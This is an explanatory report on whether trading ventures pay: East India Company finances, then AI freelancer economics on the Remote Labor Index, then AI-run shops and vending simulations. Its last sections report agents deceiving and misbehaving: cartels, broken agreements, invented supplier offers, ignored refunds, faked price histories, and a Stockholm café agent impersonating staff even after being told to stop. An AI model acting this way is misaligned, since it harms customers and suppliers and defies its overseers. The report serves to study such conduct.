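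The bills made the position look better than it was. They gave Batavia cash, but the directors had to find the same amount in Europe, so the company was in effect borrowing from its own employees. Some of the cash had also come from Europe. In the early eighteenth century the company credited a silver coin called the ducaton at 78 stuivers in Batavia, although it was worth 63 in the Netherlands. People smuggled ducatons out on the company's ships, handed them in at Batavia and collected the higher value at home with 4% interest. More than 4 million guilders went through the system in 1734–35 alone.

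The directors put up with this partly because interest rates in Asia were two or three times as high as in the Netherlands. By the 1760s, bills and precious metal together exceeded the cost of the return cargoes. After war with Britain broke out in 1780, the company tried to put off paying the bills, and then borrowed from the Dutch national and provincial governments, which it could never repay.

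### Historians on whether the Asian trade paid

Van Goor judges that Coen's plan succeeded in the seventeenth century. Prakash writes that the company's Asian trade eventually grew as large as its trade with Europe and promised large additional profits. Van Veen (2000), however, argues in *Decay or Defeat?* that during its first forty years the company was far less effective in business and war than many writers describe, and that many of its celebrated military feats were defeats or wasted men, ships and money.

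These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different years and different costs. The company was only beginning to save on silver during the period van Veen covers. A cargo that cost little silver could still be expensive if the directors had paid for a war to get it. Gaastra also warns that the Asian trade could earn less without shrinking, so its size does not prove that it was profitable.

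Historians also disagree about what went wrong later. Gaastra cites Kristof Glamann, who traced the growing need for silver to the changes in Japan and Bengal, and W. M. F. Mansvelt, who studied the company's bookkeeping. Mansvelt thought that anyone who still saw the eighteenth-century company as an Asian trading business would have to take it for a madhouse. In his view it had become an importer of colonial goods, and the deficit in Asia was part of the cost of getting them. High prices in Europe more than covered that deficit for a long time, although this became harder after 1744. Gaastra leaves open whether the main cause of the losses was poor trading, territorial expansion or a heavier bureaucracy. The losses did grow during the decades when the company became more deeply involved in the politics of Mataram, the main kingdom on Java.

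On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of Coen's claim. Trade inside Asia cut the need for silver considerably between the 1630s and the 1680s but never removed it, and nobody has shown that the trade also paid for the ships and soldiers.

### Bengal's land taxes after 1765

The English East India Company gained a local source of income besides trade. In 1765, after its army had defeated him, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes, mostly on land, in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa. The company could now use taxes from Bengal's farmers to buy Bengal's cloth and silk, which it sold in London.

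Robert Clive, who negotiated the grant, sent the directors an estimate that September. He expected revenue of 25 million rupees a year. From this he took 6 million for civil and military costs, 4.2 million for the nawab, Bengal's nominal ruler, and 2.6 million in tribute to the emperor:

25 − 6 − 4.2 − 2.6 = 12.2 million rupees

That was about £1.65 million a year, and the company planned to spend much of it on goods for export. A House of Commons committee reported in 1783 that Bengal had been sending goods worth at least £1 million a year to Europe and receiving nothing in return.

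Bengal's tax money replaced silver in India. Gaastra reports that Canton's share of the silver the English company sent to Asia rose from a fifth to a half in 1756–1762, and to more than four-fifths after 1763. The rise began before the tax grant, probably because the company was already drawing money from Bengal after its victory at Plassey in 1757. Chinese merchants still wanted silver for their tea. The Dutch had no such revenue and sent 9.3 million guilders to Bengal in the 1760s and 11 million in the 1770s. They also sold bills there to Englishmen who wanted to send their fortunes home, so some of the money Englishmen made in Bengal paid for Dutch cargoes.

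Tax collection was attractive as a business because the company did not have to offer the taxpayers anything they wanted. But it needed an army to hold the territory, and military spending soon reduced the surplus that Clive had promised. Tax revenue also depended on harvests. A famine in 1769–1770 may have killed millions of people, yet Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported that the company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768. He attributed this to the company's use of force to keep collections up.

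The surplus was also in the wrong place. The company owed dividends, customs duties and, from 1767, £400,000 a year to the British government, all in London. It could use rupees from Calcutta to pay these only after it had bought cloth with them, shipped the cloth for half a year and sold it. Shareholders had heard Clive's figures and did not want to wait, and by 1771 they had pushed the dividend up to 12.5%.

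In 1772 the East India Company ran out of cash in London, with more than £1.2 million in bills from India to pay, and the Bank of England would not lend it enough. It turned to the government, and in 1773 Parliament approved an emergency loan of £1.4 million, capped the dividend at 6% until the company repaid the loan, and chose the first governor-general and council to run Bengal.

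## Remote work: what an AI freelancer would earn and spend

An AI agent that sells its work online needs much less seed money than a company sending ships to Asia. One attempt at a job may cost it $50, and it can find out within days whether the client accepts the result. Whether it could cover its own costs depends mostly on how often clients would accept its work and how much it spends on rejected attempts.

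The best evidence on what an AI freelancer would earn and spend comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 real freelance projects with a combined price of $143,991. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, developed it with the data company Scale AI.

### The 240 projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work, and bought samples of their past jobs for an average of $41 each. They discarded more than half of the samples and added some work from elsewhere online. Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for 3D models and five short animations of a pair of earbuds, based on a few pictures. Others ask for floor plans, a browser game or an interactive map of happiness scores around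 the world. The professionals spent a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours on each project.

The agent receives the brief and the files, cannot ask questions and submits its work once. Three trained evaluators compare that work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, and it can serve as the success rate in an AI freelancer's accounts.

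Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, partly because the early agents' mistakes were easy to spot. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. About 36% of deliveries were incomplete and 46% were poor quality.

### From 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%.

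Part of the rise came from better working conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. In July the agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor when a job needed one. A second agent inspected each delivery as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved, but this matters less here because an agent working for money could use the same set-up.

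Some reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The score corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. The ranking on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives 15.8%.

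That ranking dates from July, and AI companies have released stronger models since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The Center for AI Safety considers computer use one of the agents' weakest skills, so the July scores probably understate what an agent could do at the end of 2026, though it is hard to say by how much. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own office in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

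### Income and cost per attempt

The 240 projects pay $143,991 in total, an average of about $600 each. The paper also gives an average of $632.60, apparently because that figure covers only the 95% of projects whose price the researchers know. In the July tests, each agent had a spending cap of $50 per project, except Fable 5, whose cap was $150 because its tokens cost more.

At a success rate of 15.8%, Fable 5 would earn 0.158 × $600, or about $95 per attempt. If it spent the full $150 each time, it would lose about $55 per attempt. Over all 240 projects, it would spend $36,000 and earn about $22,800. It would need a success rate of 25% ($150/$600) to break even. Opus 4.8 would earn $50 and spend $50 per attempt, so it would break even at its success rate of 8.3%. GPT-5.5 would lose about $12 per attempt.

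These losses are probably overestimated, because an agent does not spend the full cap every time. The Center chose the caps so that few projects would reach them. In the 2025 tests the cap was $30, but the average delivery cost $2.34 to produce. If Fable 5 spent half its cap on average, it would make $20 per attempt instead of losing $55.

The $600 average is also doubtful, and here the error probably overstates the agent's earnings. Half of the projects paid $200 or less, while the largest paid $22,500 and accounts for about $94 of the average. An agent that completed only that project and failed the other 239 would earn almost as much as Fable 5 does for 38 successes in the calculation.

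Mazeika and colleagues added up the prices of the projects that agents completed in 2025. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects. The six agents in the main results had 25 successes between them, worth $5,768 in total, or about $231 per success. The sample is small, especially if different agents completed some of the same projects, but it suggests that agents did better on cheaper jobs. The table shows how much this matters.

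| Agent | Success rate | Income per attempt at $600 per success | Income per attempt at $231 per success | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $36 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $19 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $14 | $50 |

At $231 per success, Fable 5 would have to spend less than a quarter of its cap to make a profit. Its actual income may well lie between the two estimates. The Center found that success rates in July did not fall as projects got longer, and longer projects generally pay more. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, warns of a similar bias in its own comparison of AI and human costs, because AIs may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

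The much weaker agents of 2025 would have made money. They earned about $4 per attempt ($5,768 in 1,440 attempts) and spent $2.34. A success rate of 2% can be profitable if failures cost almost nothing. But about 98 of every 100 clients would have received work they could not use, and no marketplace would tolerate that for long.

### Choosing jobs

A real freelancer would choose its projects rather than take 240 at random. The 2025 agents did well at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts. Suppose an agent spends $50 on each logo job it attempts, succeeds on 40% of them and is paid $200 for each success. It makes an average of $30 per attempt, even though it might lose money on the full set of projects.

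The agent would have to find out which jobs it can do, because how long a job takes a person is a poor guide. The Center reports that agents finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

An agent that sold only reports and articles would probably satisfy far more than 15.8% of its clients, provided it could still find people who wanted to pay for them. Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of the Remote Labor Index because AI could already do many of those jobs. Brand and Burnham note that the remaining projects lean towards multimedia because evaluators had to be able to judge them by eye or ear. They also describe GDPval, an OpenAI test of mostly research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had equalled or beaten professionals on 74% of those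 tasks, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%.

It would also help if the agent could recognise and withhold its own bad work. The Center built an automated judge that opened both deliveries and compared them, and tuned it to match human verdicts on older AI models. The judge passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, but human evaluators accepted only 8.3%. Even if the judge had passed every acceptable project, more than half of the work it passed would have been unacceptable, and almost two-thirds for GPT-5.5. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture in place of a real rendering. A client who opened the model would presumably refuse to pay.

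### Finding clients and keeping them

The test gives the agent its jobs for free, but on Upwork, clients post a job and choose among proposals, or search for a freelancer and invite one. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) lists what clients can see before they hire: a freelancer's description, skills, education, past employment, portfolio, ratings, written feedback, badges such as "Top Rated", and hourly rate. A new AI freelancer could write a good description and set a low rate, but it would have no honest work history to show.

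Work on the platform is scarce even for people who have an account. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers who had found work there in 2022. Between 2021 and early 2026, these freelancers averaged 2.17 new contracts a quarter, and a typical freelancer had none in more than half of the quarters. At $95 per attempt, 2.17 contracts would bring Fable 5 about $206 a quarter before costs. It could win more work by opening many accounts, if it could get past the platform's identity checks.

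Failed jobs would also damage the agent's reputation, in addition to wasting money on tokens. With a success rate of 15.8%, about five out of six clients would be dissatisfied, and their ratings would stay on the agent's profile. Siddiq and Zhang cite earlier research in which clients first tried cheap freelancers with weak reputations, then moved to better-known ones after bad results. An agent might therefore get its first few jobs fairly easily and then struggle to get more.

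Their own results are more encouraging for a cheap newcomer. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, information about skills, experience and reputation became about 7.8% less important for predicting whom clients hired in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, compared with work that had no exposure. Price became about 1.1% more important, and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers. The effects are modest, and the researchers had only one snapshot of most profile details, from March 2026. But if clients care less about who does the work and more about the price, an unknown seller is more likely to be hired, though less likely to be able to charge much.

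Some clients may not want to buy from an AI at any price. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported Upwork data in which managers trusted people, with or without AI, more than the output of AI alone, and the gap was widening. That was in June 2025, and much better models have appeared since.

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), Upwork's Human+AI Productivity Index found that advanced agents working alone completed only a limited share of simple tasks. They did significantly better with human input, and better still with several rounds of it. The index counts completed tasks, so it is weaker evidence of earnings than records of what clients paid agents.

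The Remote Labor Index may be too harsh in one respect. Brand and Burnham object that agents in such tests work from a single fixed prompt, whereas people go back and forth with a client about what the client wants and what needs changing. With a client's comments, an agent might have fixed some of the work that evaluators rejected. But each revision adds to the agent's spending on tokens, and a client who has to supervise it closely will expect to pay less. Brand and Burnham also think the tests don't show that AI could do a whole job, because each task comes with all the information it requires. They consider this less of a flaw for freelance projects, which usually have little context anyway.

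Small overheads could absorb the agent's whole profit. Suppose the platform takes 10% of each fee, and the agent sends ten proposals for every job it wins, spending a dollar in tokens on each. This would reduce Fable 5's earnings per attempt from $95 to about $75, cancelling the $20 profit it would make by spending half its cap.

### What a 13-fold fall in cost would do

The cost of running an AI is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

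If the cost of Fable 5's freelance work fell at that rate, an attempt that costs $150 in July 2026 would cost about $11.50 a year later. The break-even success rate for a $600 job would drop from 25% to 1.9%. Even if its work got no better, the agent would go from losing $55 per attempt to making about $83. If each success paid only $231, it would still make $25 per attempt.

The AI would not need to wait the whole year. At $600 per success, the cost has to fall only from $150 to $95, which would take about two months. At $231 per success, it has to fall to $36, which would take between six and seven months.

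The rate at which token prices fall is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch estimate that prices for a given performance fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites *Cost-of-Pass*, which found declines of 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.23-fold on another. At 3.23-fold, the attempt would still cost $46 after a year. The agent would make money if it earned $600 per success, but would lose about $10 per attempt if it earned $231 per success.

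Roodman (2026) explains in *The plunging price of thought* that the 13-fold figure comes from five tests of maths, science and games of skill. Designing a bathroom is a different kind of task. One reader objected under Roodman and Bye's article that finished work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve it, and that the combined cost probably falls much more slowly. The objection is reasonable, though an agent working alone would have no person to pay.

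The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* gives a recent example from Anthropic, which says its Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on many tasks and costs less than the earlier Opus 5. An agent could cut its costs within months by switching models promptly, but other agents could do the same.

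### Why the fees would fall too

The $83 profit assumes that clients still pay $600 for work that costs very little to produce. If many sellers use the same model, competition can push the price down to the expected cost of one success. At Fable 5's cap in July 2026, that cost is $150/0.158, or about $950, so a person who charges $600 is cheaper. After a 13-fold fall in cost, the expected cost of one success is about $73. An agent charging $73 earns and spends $11.50 per attempt, so it has nothing left for growth.

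Better models make this worse for any agent that does not switch to them. Suppose a rival's model also costs $11.50 per attempt but succeeds half the time. The rival can break even by charging $23 per completed job. At that price, an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time loses about $8 per attempt. To stay in business, it has to keep buying access to the newest models, and it would need a company willing to sell it that access.

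Clients can also run the model themselves and save the seller's margin and the platform's fee, though they then have to check the result. The evaluators in 2025 needed about 11 minutes per delivery, so checking is quick when mistakes are obvious. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that companies selling AI services face the same difficulty, because customers have little reason to stay with one supplier when something better and cheaper is always a few months away. A seller who could reliably tell good work from bad would still have something to offer, but agents are poor at this.

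Some of this is already happening in freelance markets. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing business in contracts of $500 or less. More than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index fall in that range. The data firm Vollna counted over 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025 and found fewer postings in 11 of 12 categories. Postings fell by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. Clients are therefore buying fewer of the reports and articles that an agent could most easily sell. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects, where a seller with no history would have to start, fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

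Demand for other work is growing. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while the average income per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total income from them rose by about 65%. But income from basic AI work that only requires execution fell by 28%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Upwork (2026) says that AI has raised the premium on work that depends on judgment. Much of the new money seems to go to people who can direct AI and take responsibility for the result, and an agent with no reputation would struggle to compete with them.

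An AI freelancer's most profitable period may therefore be short. It would begin when a new model can first do some kind of work cheaply enough to make a profit, and end when other sellers and clients start using the same model. An agent that started early could save a good profit in those months, but it would have to find another kind of work before the price fell.

Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so part of the fall in token prices may be a subsidy to users. If an AI freelancer buys tokens below cost, its profit depends on the seller's investors, even though it has none of its own. If those investors stopped covering the losses, the freelancer's costs would rise.

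## AI-run shops and cafés: sales against costs

An AI agent that runs a shop has more costs than one that sells its own work online. It has to buy stock before it can sell anything, rent somewhere to sell it, and pay people to unpack boxes and serve customers. Most of the evidence on whether sales can cover these costs comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives AI agents real businesses to run and studies how they run them. It began this work in early 2025 with a fridge in Anthropic's office.

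### Project Vend

For about a month, an agent nicknamed Claudius, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop consisting of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. It chose the stock, set the prices and chatted on Slack with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius lost money, largely because it sold things too cheaply. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed, the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. This caused the business's steepest fall in value. Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were almost its only customers, and charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where the same drink was free. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack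 of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee persuaded it to abolish discount codes, but it resumed offering them within days.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that Anthropic and Andon Labs then moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, keep track of customers and orders, compare suppliers' prices in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Prices went up and waits got longer, but Anthropic counts this rule among the changes that helped most. A second agent took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit.

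Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. In one message it set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, reported $2,649.20 so far, and miscalculated the remaining amount by $64. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Seymour Cash's management.

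Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December 2025, when the business had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, and the improvement may be partly due to customers growing tired of pressing Claudius for deals. But when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test a machine in their office, they talked it into giving away its stock. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent there started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before going broke.

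The accounts of Project Vend are incomplete:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Reported result | Loss over the month | Profit in most weeks |
| Restocking and other physical work | Andon Labs charged an hourly fee | No cost given |
| Running the model | No cost given | No cost given |
| Premises | Anthropic's office | Offices in three cities |

Neither report gives token costs, so the second phase's profit may not account for the agent's own running costs. The agents also needed what Anthropic calls "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves, got the agents out of trouble with customers, and checked every purchase before it went through. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit. A business with no backer would have had to pay for the machine itself. Project Vend showed that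 an agent can sell goods for more than it pays for them, but it is not known whether the margin would have covered the agent's tokens and its helpers' time.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a physical shop in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in San Francisco's fashionable Cow Hollow neighborhood and gave Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. Luna found painters online, chose books, candles, games and snacks to sell, and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

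An early Bloomberg report, as summarised by the Ukrainian site Bzh.life, put the shop's losses at about $13,000. Luna had also sought outside capital by applying for credit, although it had $100,000 in the bank. The shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even, by its own estimate.

The shop has come nowhere near that. etailment (2026), a German retail news site, reports that after five months it had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that a reporter from the local news site SFGATE saw much the same balance on monitors inside the shop in September.

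Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* gives a different figure. Drawing on the *New York Times*, it reported in August that Luna was "down $62,000". A loss that large would have left only $38,000 in the account, and the balance would then have had to rise by more than $22,000 within weeks, which is more than the shop had taken in since it opened. Most likely $62,000 was the amount left, and somebody changed "down to" to "down". The figure could also include the cost of the AI, which together with the loss in the account came to nearly $60,000 by September.

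| Andon Market, April to September 2026 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | $20,000 |
| Spending from Luna's account | $60,000 |
| Loss in the account | $40,000 |
| Cost of running the AI | $20,000 |
| Loss including the AI | $60,000 |

The last line assumes that the account does not pay for the AI. etailment describes this cost as a bill that Andon Labs owes Anthropic, and the figures also support the assumption. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI ($20,000) add up to $57,500, which would leave at most $2,500 for the painters, all the stock and the wages of two or three people. Unless the landlord gave the shop some free months, Andon Labs must have paid at least one of the big bills from other funds.

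The true loss may therefore be well above $60,000. Two full-time workers at an assumed $20 an hour would cost about $35,000 over five months. If Andon Labs also paid those wages separately, the loss would be closer to $95,000.

The shop took in about $133 a day and the AI's tokens cost about the same, which left nothing for stock or rent. SFGATE's reporter thought that sales were far below token costs, which would be even worse. Rent was another $250 a day. Luna's estimate of $500 a day looks far too low if it refers to sales. If goods cost half of what they sell for, $500 in sales leaves $250, which only covers the rent. To cover the AI as well, the shop would have to sell about $770 worth of goods a day. With one clerk working eight hours at $20 an hour, it would need almost $1,100, about eight times what it actually sold.

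Falling token prices would help a shop less than a freelancer. Running Luna costs about $4,000 a month. If that cost fell 13-fold in a year, the rate Roodman and Bye estimate for several tests of AI, it would drop to about $300. The rent would still be $7,500, which is more than the shop's sales of about $4,000.

### Why the shop sold so little

SFGATE's reporter described the shop as well placed to attract passers-by, but found nobody else inside on a sunny weekday afternoon and compared the stock to joke Christmas presents. To buy a can of Olipop soda, the reporter had to order it from Luna by phone, and Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. When an *IEEE Spectrum* journalist spoke to a clerk an hour into a shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything.

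Luna's high prices didn't help its sales. etailment found a history of the atomic bomb priced at $48, when it usually sold for $25. One employee said Luna bought many of its products from Amazon, where customers could buy them too. A shop that pays close to retail prices for its stock has to charge well above retail to make a margin.

Luna's management also caused problems that the accounts do not show. It approved every request for time off, including some last-minute ones that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. It let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, though in August it dismissed one worker for being late, leaving the counter and charging snacks to the shop's credit card. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", and a colleague told the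 *New York Times* that Luna forgets things and needs more bossing than a normal boss. Luna cost $4,000 a month, and it is not obvious that this was cheaper than a human manager for such a small shop, especially when the employees were doing part of the managing.

### Andon Café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona hires the baristas, who make the coffee, and orders the supplies. By May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, according to an Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

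| Andon Café, mid-April to May 2026 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | $5,700 |
| Spending, if sales went into the same budget | $22,000 |
| Loss | $16,000 |

At that point the loss was easy to excuse. Much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs for the café, and some had gone on mistakes. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, and that the baristas displayed its odder purchases on a shelf called the Hall of Shame. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, Mona also signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices, because the supplier did not ask for Sweden's digital identity, which Mona lacked.

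In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) found in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. At an assumed $7 per purchase, nine sales would bring in $63, and if the tokens also cost $63, nothing would be left for coffee beans, wages or rent. Setup costs were therefore probably not the main problem, because if they had been, the café should have been close to breaking even by the autumn.

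The café's sales seem to have fallen over time. It reached $5,700 in sales by the end of May at the latest, so it averaged at least about $124 a day in its first weeks. Many of those early customers came to see a café run by an AI, and they could talk to Mona through a telephone on the wall. An agent that depends on curious customers should expect its income to fall as more businesses put an AI in charge.

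### The simulated vending machine

In simulations, the same kinds of model make substantial profits. Andon Labs built the first version of Vending-Bench in late 2024, before it had any real machines. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, which takes tens of thousands of steps. The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.5, tried to report a supposed hack of its bank account to the FBI. Claude Opus 4 beat the company's human baseline in May 2025, and scores have kept rising.

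Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, starts each agent with $500 and ranks it by its bank balance at the end of the year. The company made the test harsher after its experience with real machines. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business after the agent has paid. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5, which held the record earlier in 2026 with $11,182.

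Those agents had no competitors. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. The scores in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) show how much competition reduces agents' earnings.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
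| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Even the best of these results is small compared with a real shop's bills. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its $500 by 31, but its profit comes to about $41 a day, less than a third of what Luna's tokens cost. A larger stake would not grow 31-fold, because one vending machine can serve only a limited number of customers. Claude Opus 5 planned to install a second machine, although the rules allowed only one.

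### Why the real businesses lose money

The gap narrows when the same kind of business is compared. Andon Labs says that by the end of 2025 the best models could run the real vending machine at Anthropic's office profitably, much as they do in the simulation. This claim comes from the essay that launched the company's business platform in September 2026, available in French as *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*. The same essay attributes the losses of the shop and the café to rent and wages, which a vending machine hardly has.

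Rent and wages don't fully explain Andon Market's loss. The shop took $20,000 in sales and its AI cost $20,000, so even without them it would have lost the full cost of its stock.

In a newer experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from them in the real world. In early December 2026, the public list showed 15 businesses, all of which had lost money, from $18 to $503 each. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, or nearly $230 per sale. Ten had sold nothing, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which had made two sales, had lost the most. The businesses sell online and need no shop or baristas, so their losses so far have little to do with rent. New businesses often lose money at first, however, and some of these may yet find buyers.

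The real businesses lack customers. In Vending-Bench Arena, the machines stand on a busy tourist street. At Anthropic, hundreds of employees had a reason to play with Claudius, and it could advertise to all of them in one Slack channel. Luna and the online agents had to persuade strangers to come, and mostly failed. The freelancer in the previous section would have the same trouble finding clients, but it could stop spending when it had no work, while Luna owes rent even when no one comes in.

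### Price-fixing and broken promises

Some of the money in the simulation also came from behaviour that a real business could not rely on. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its rivals in early 2026, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. When one competitor ran short of stock, Claude sold it chocolate bars at a large markup.

Inc. Russia, the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc., describes a later series with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each bottle cost them $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 to 64 cents a bottle, and Opus sold no water overnight. When Opus matched the $2.14 price the next day, Sol complained to the management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified.

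Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six games. It broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It also sold goods to its rivals at a discount on condition that they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It invented cheaper offers from other suppliers to negotiate better terms. It never lied outright to customers, but it deliberately ignored some who were entitled to a refund. The agents could complain to management, which accepted every complaint but did not act on any of them.

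A model can get a high score without colluding. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games in September 2026, and Andon Labs found no cartels in that series. But all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, which would eventually lead a real supplier to stop delivering.

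Andon Labs accepts that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the test provides individual observations more than a firm basis for comparing the models' trustworthiness. A model that lies to an imaginary supplier may be like a person bluffing in a board game. This reading is more plausible if models understand their circumstances, and Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News that models used to seem confused about what they were but now have "a pretty good grasp on their situation". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, while nobody has shown that today's models do.

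There is a little evidence from outside the simulation. Mona wrote to the Stockholm alcohol licensing authority under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it thought officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it used another employee's name. Luna has mostly erred by being too kind to its staff. Press reports on the two businesses mention no attempt to fix prices with competitors, but two small businesses are too few to show whether a model would form a cartel when real money was at stake.

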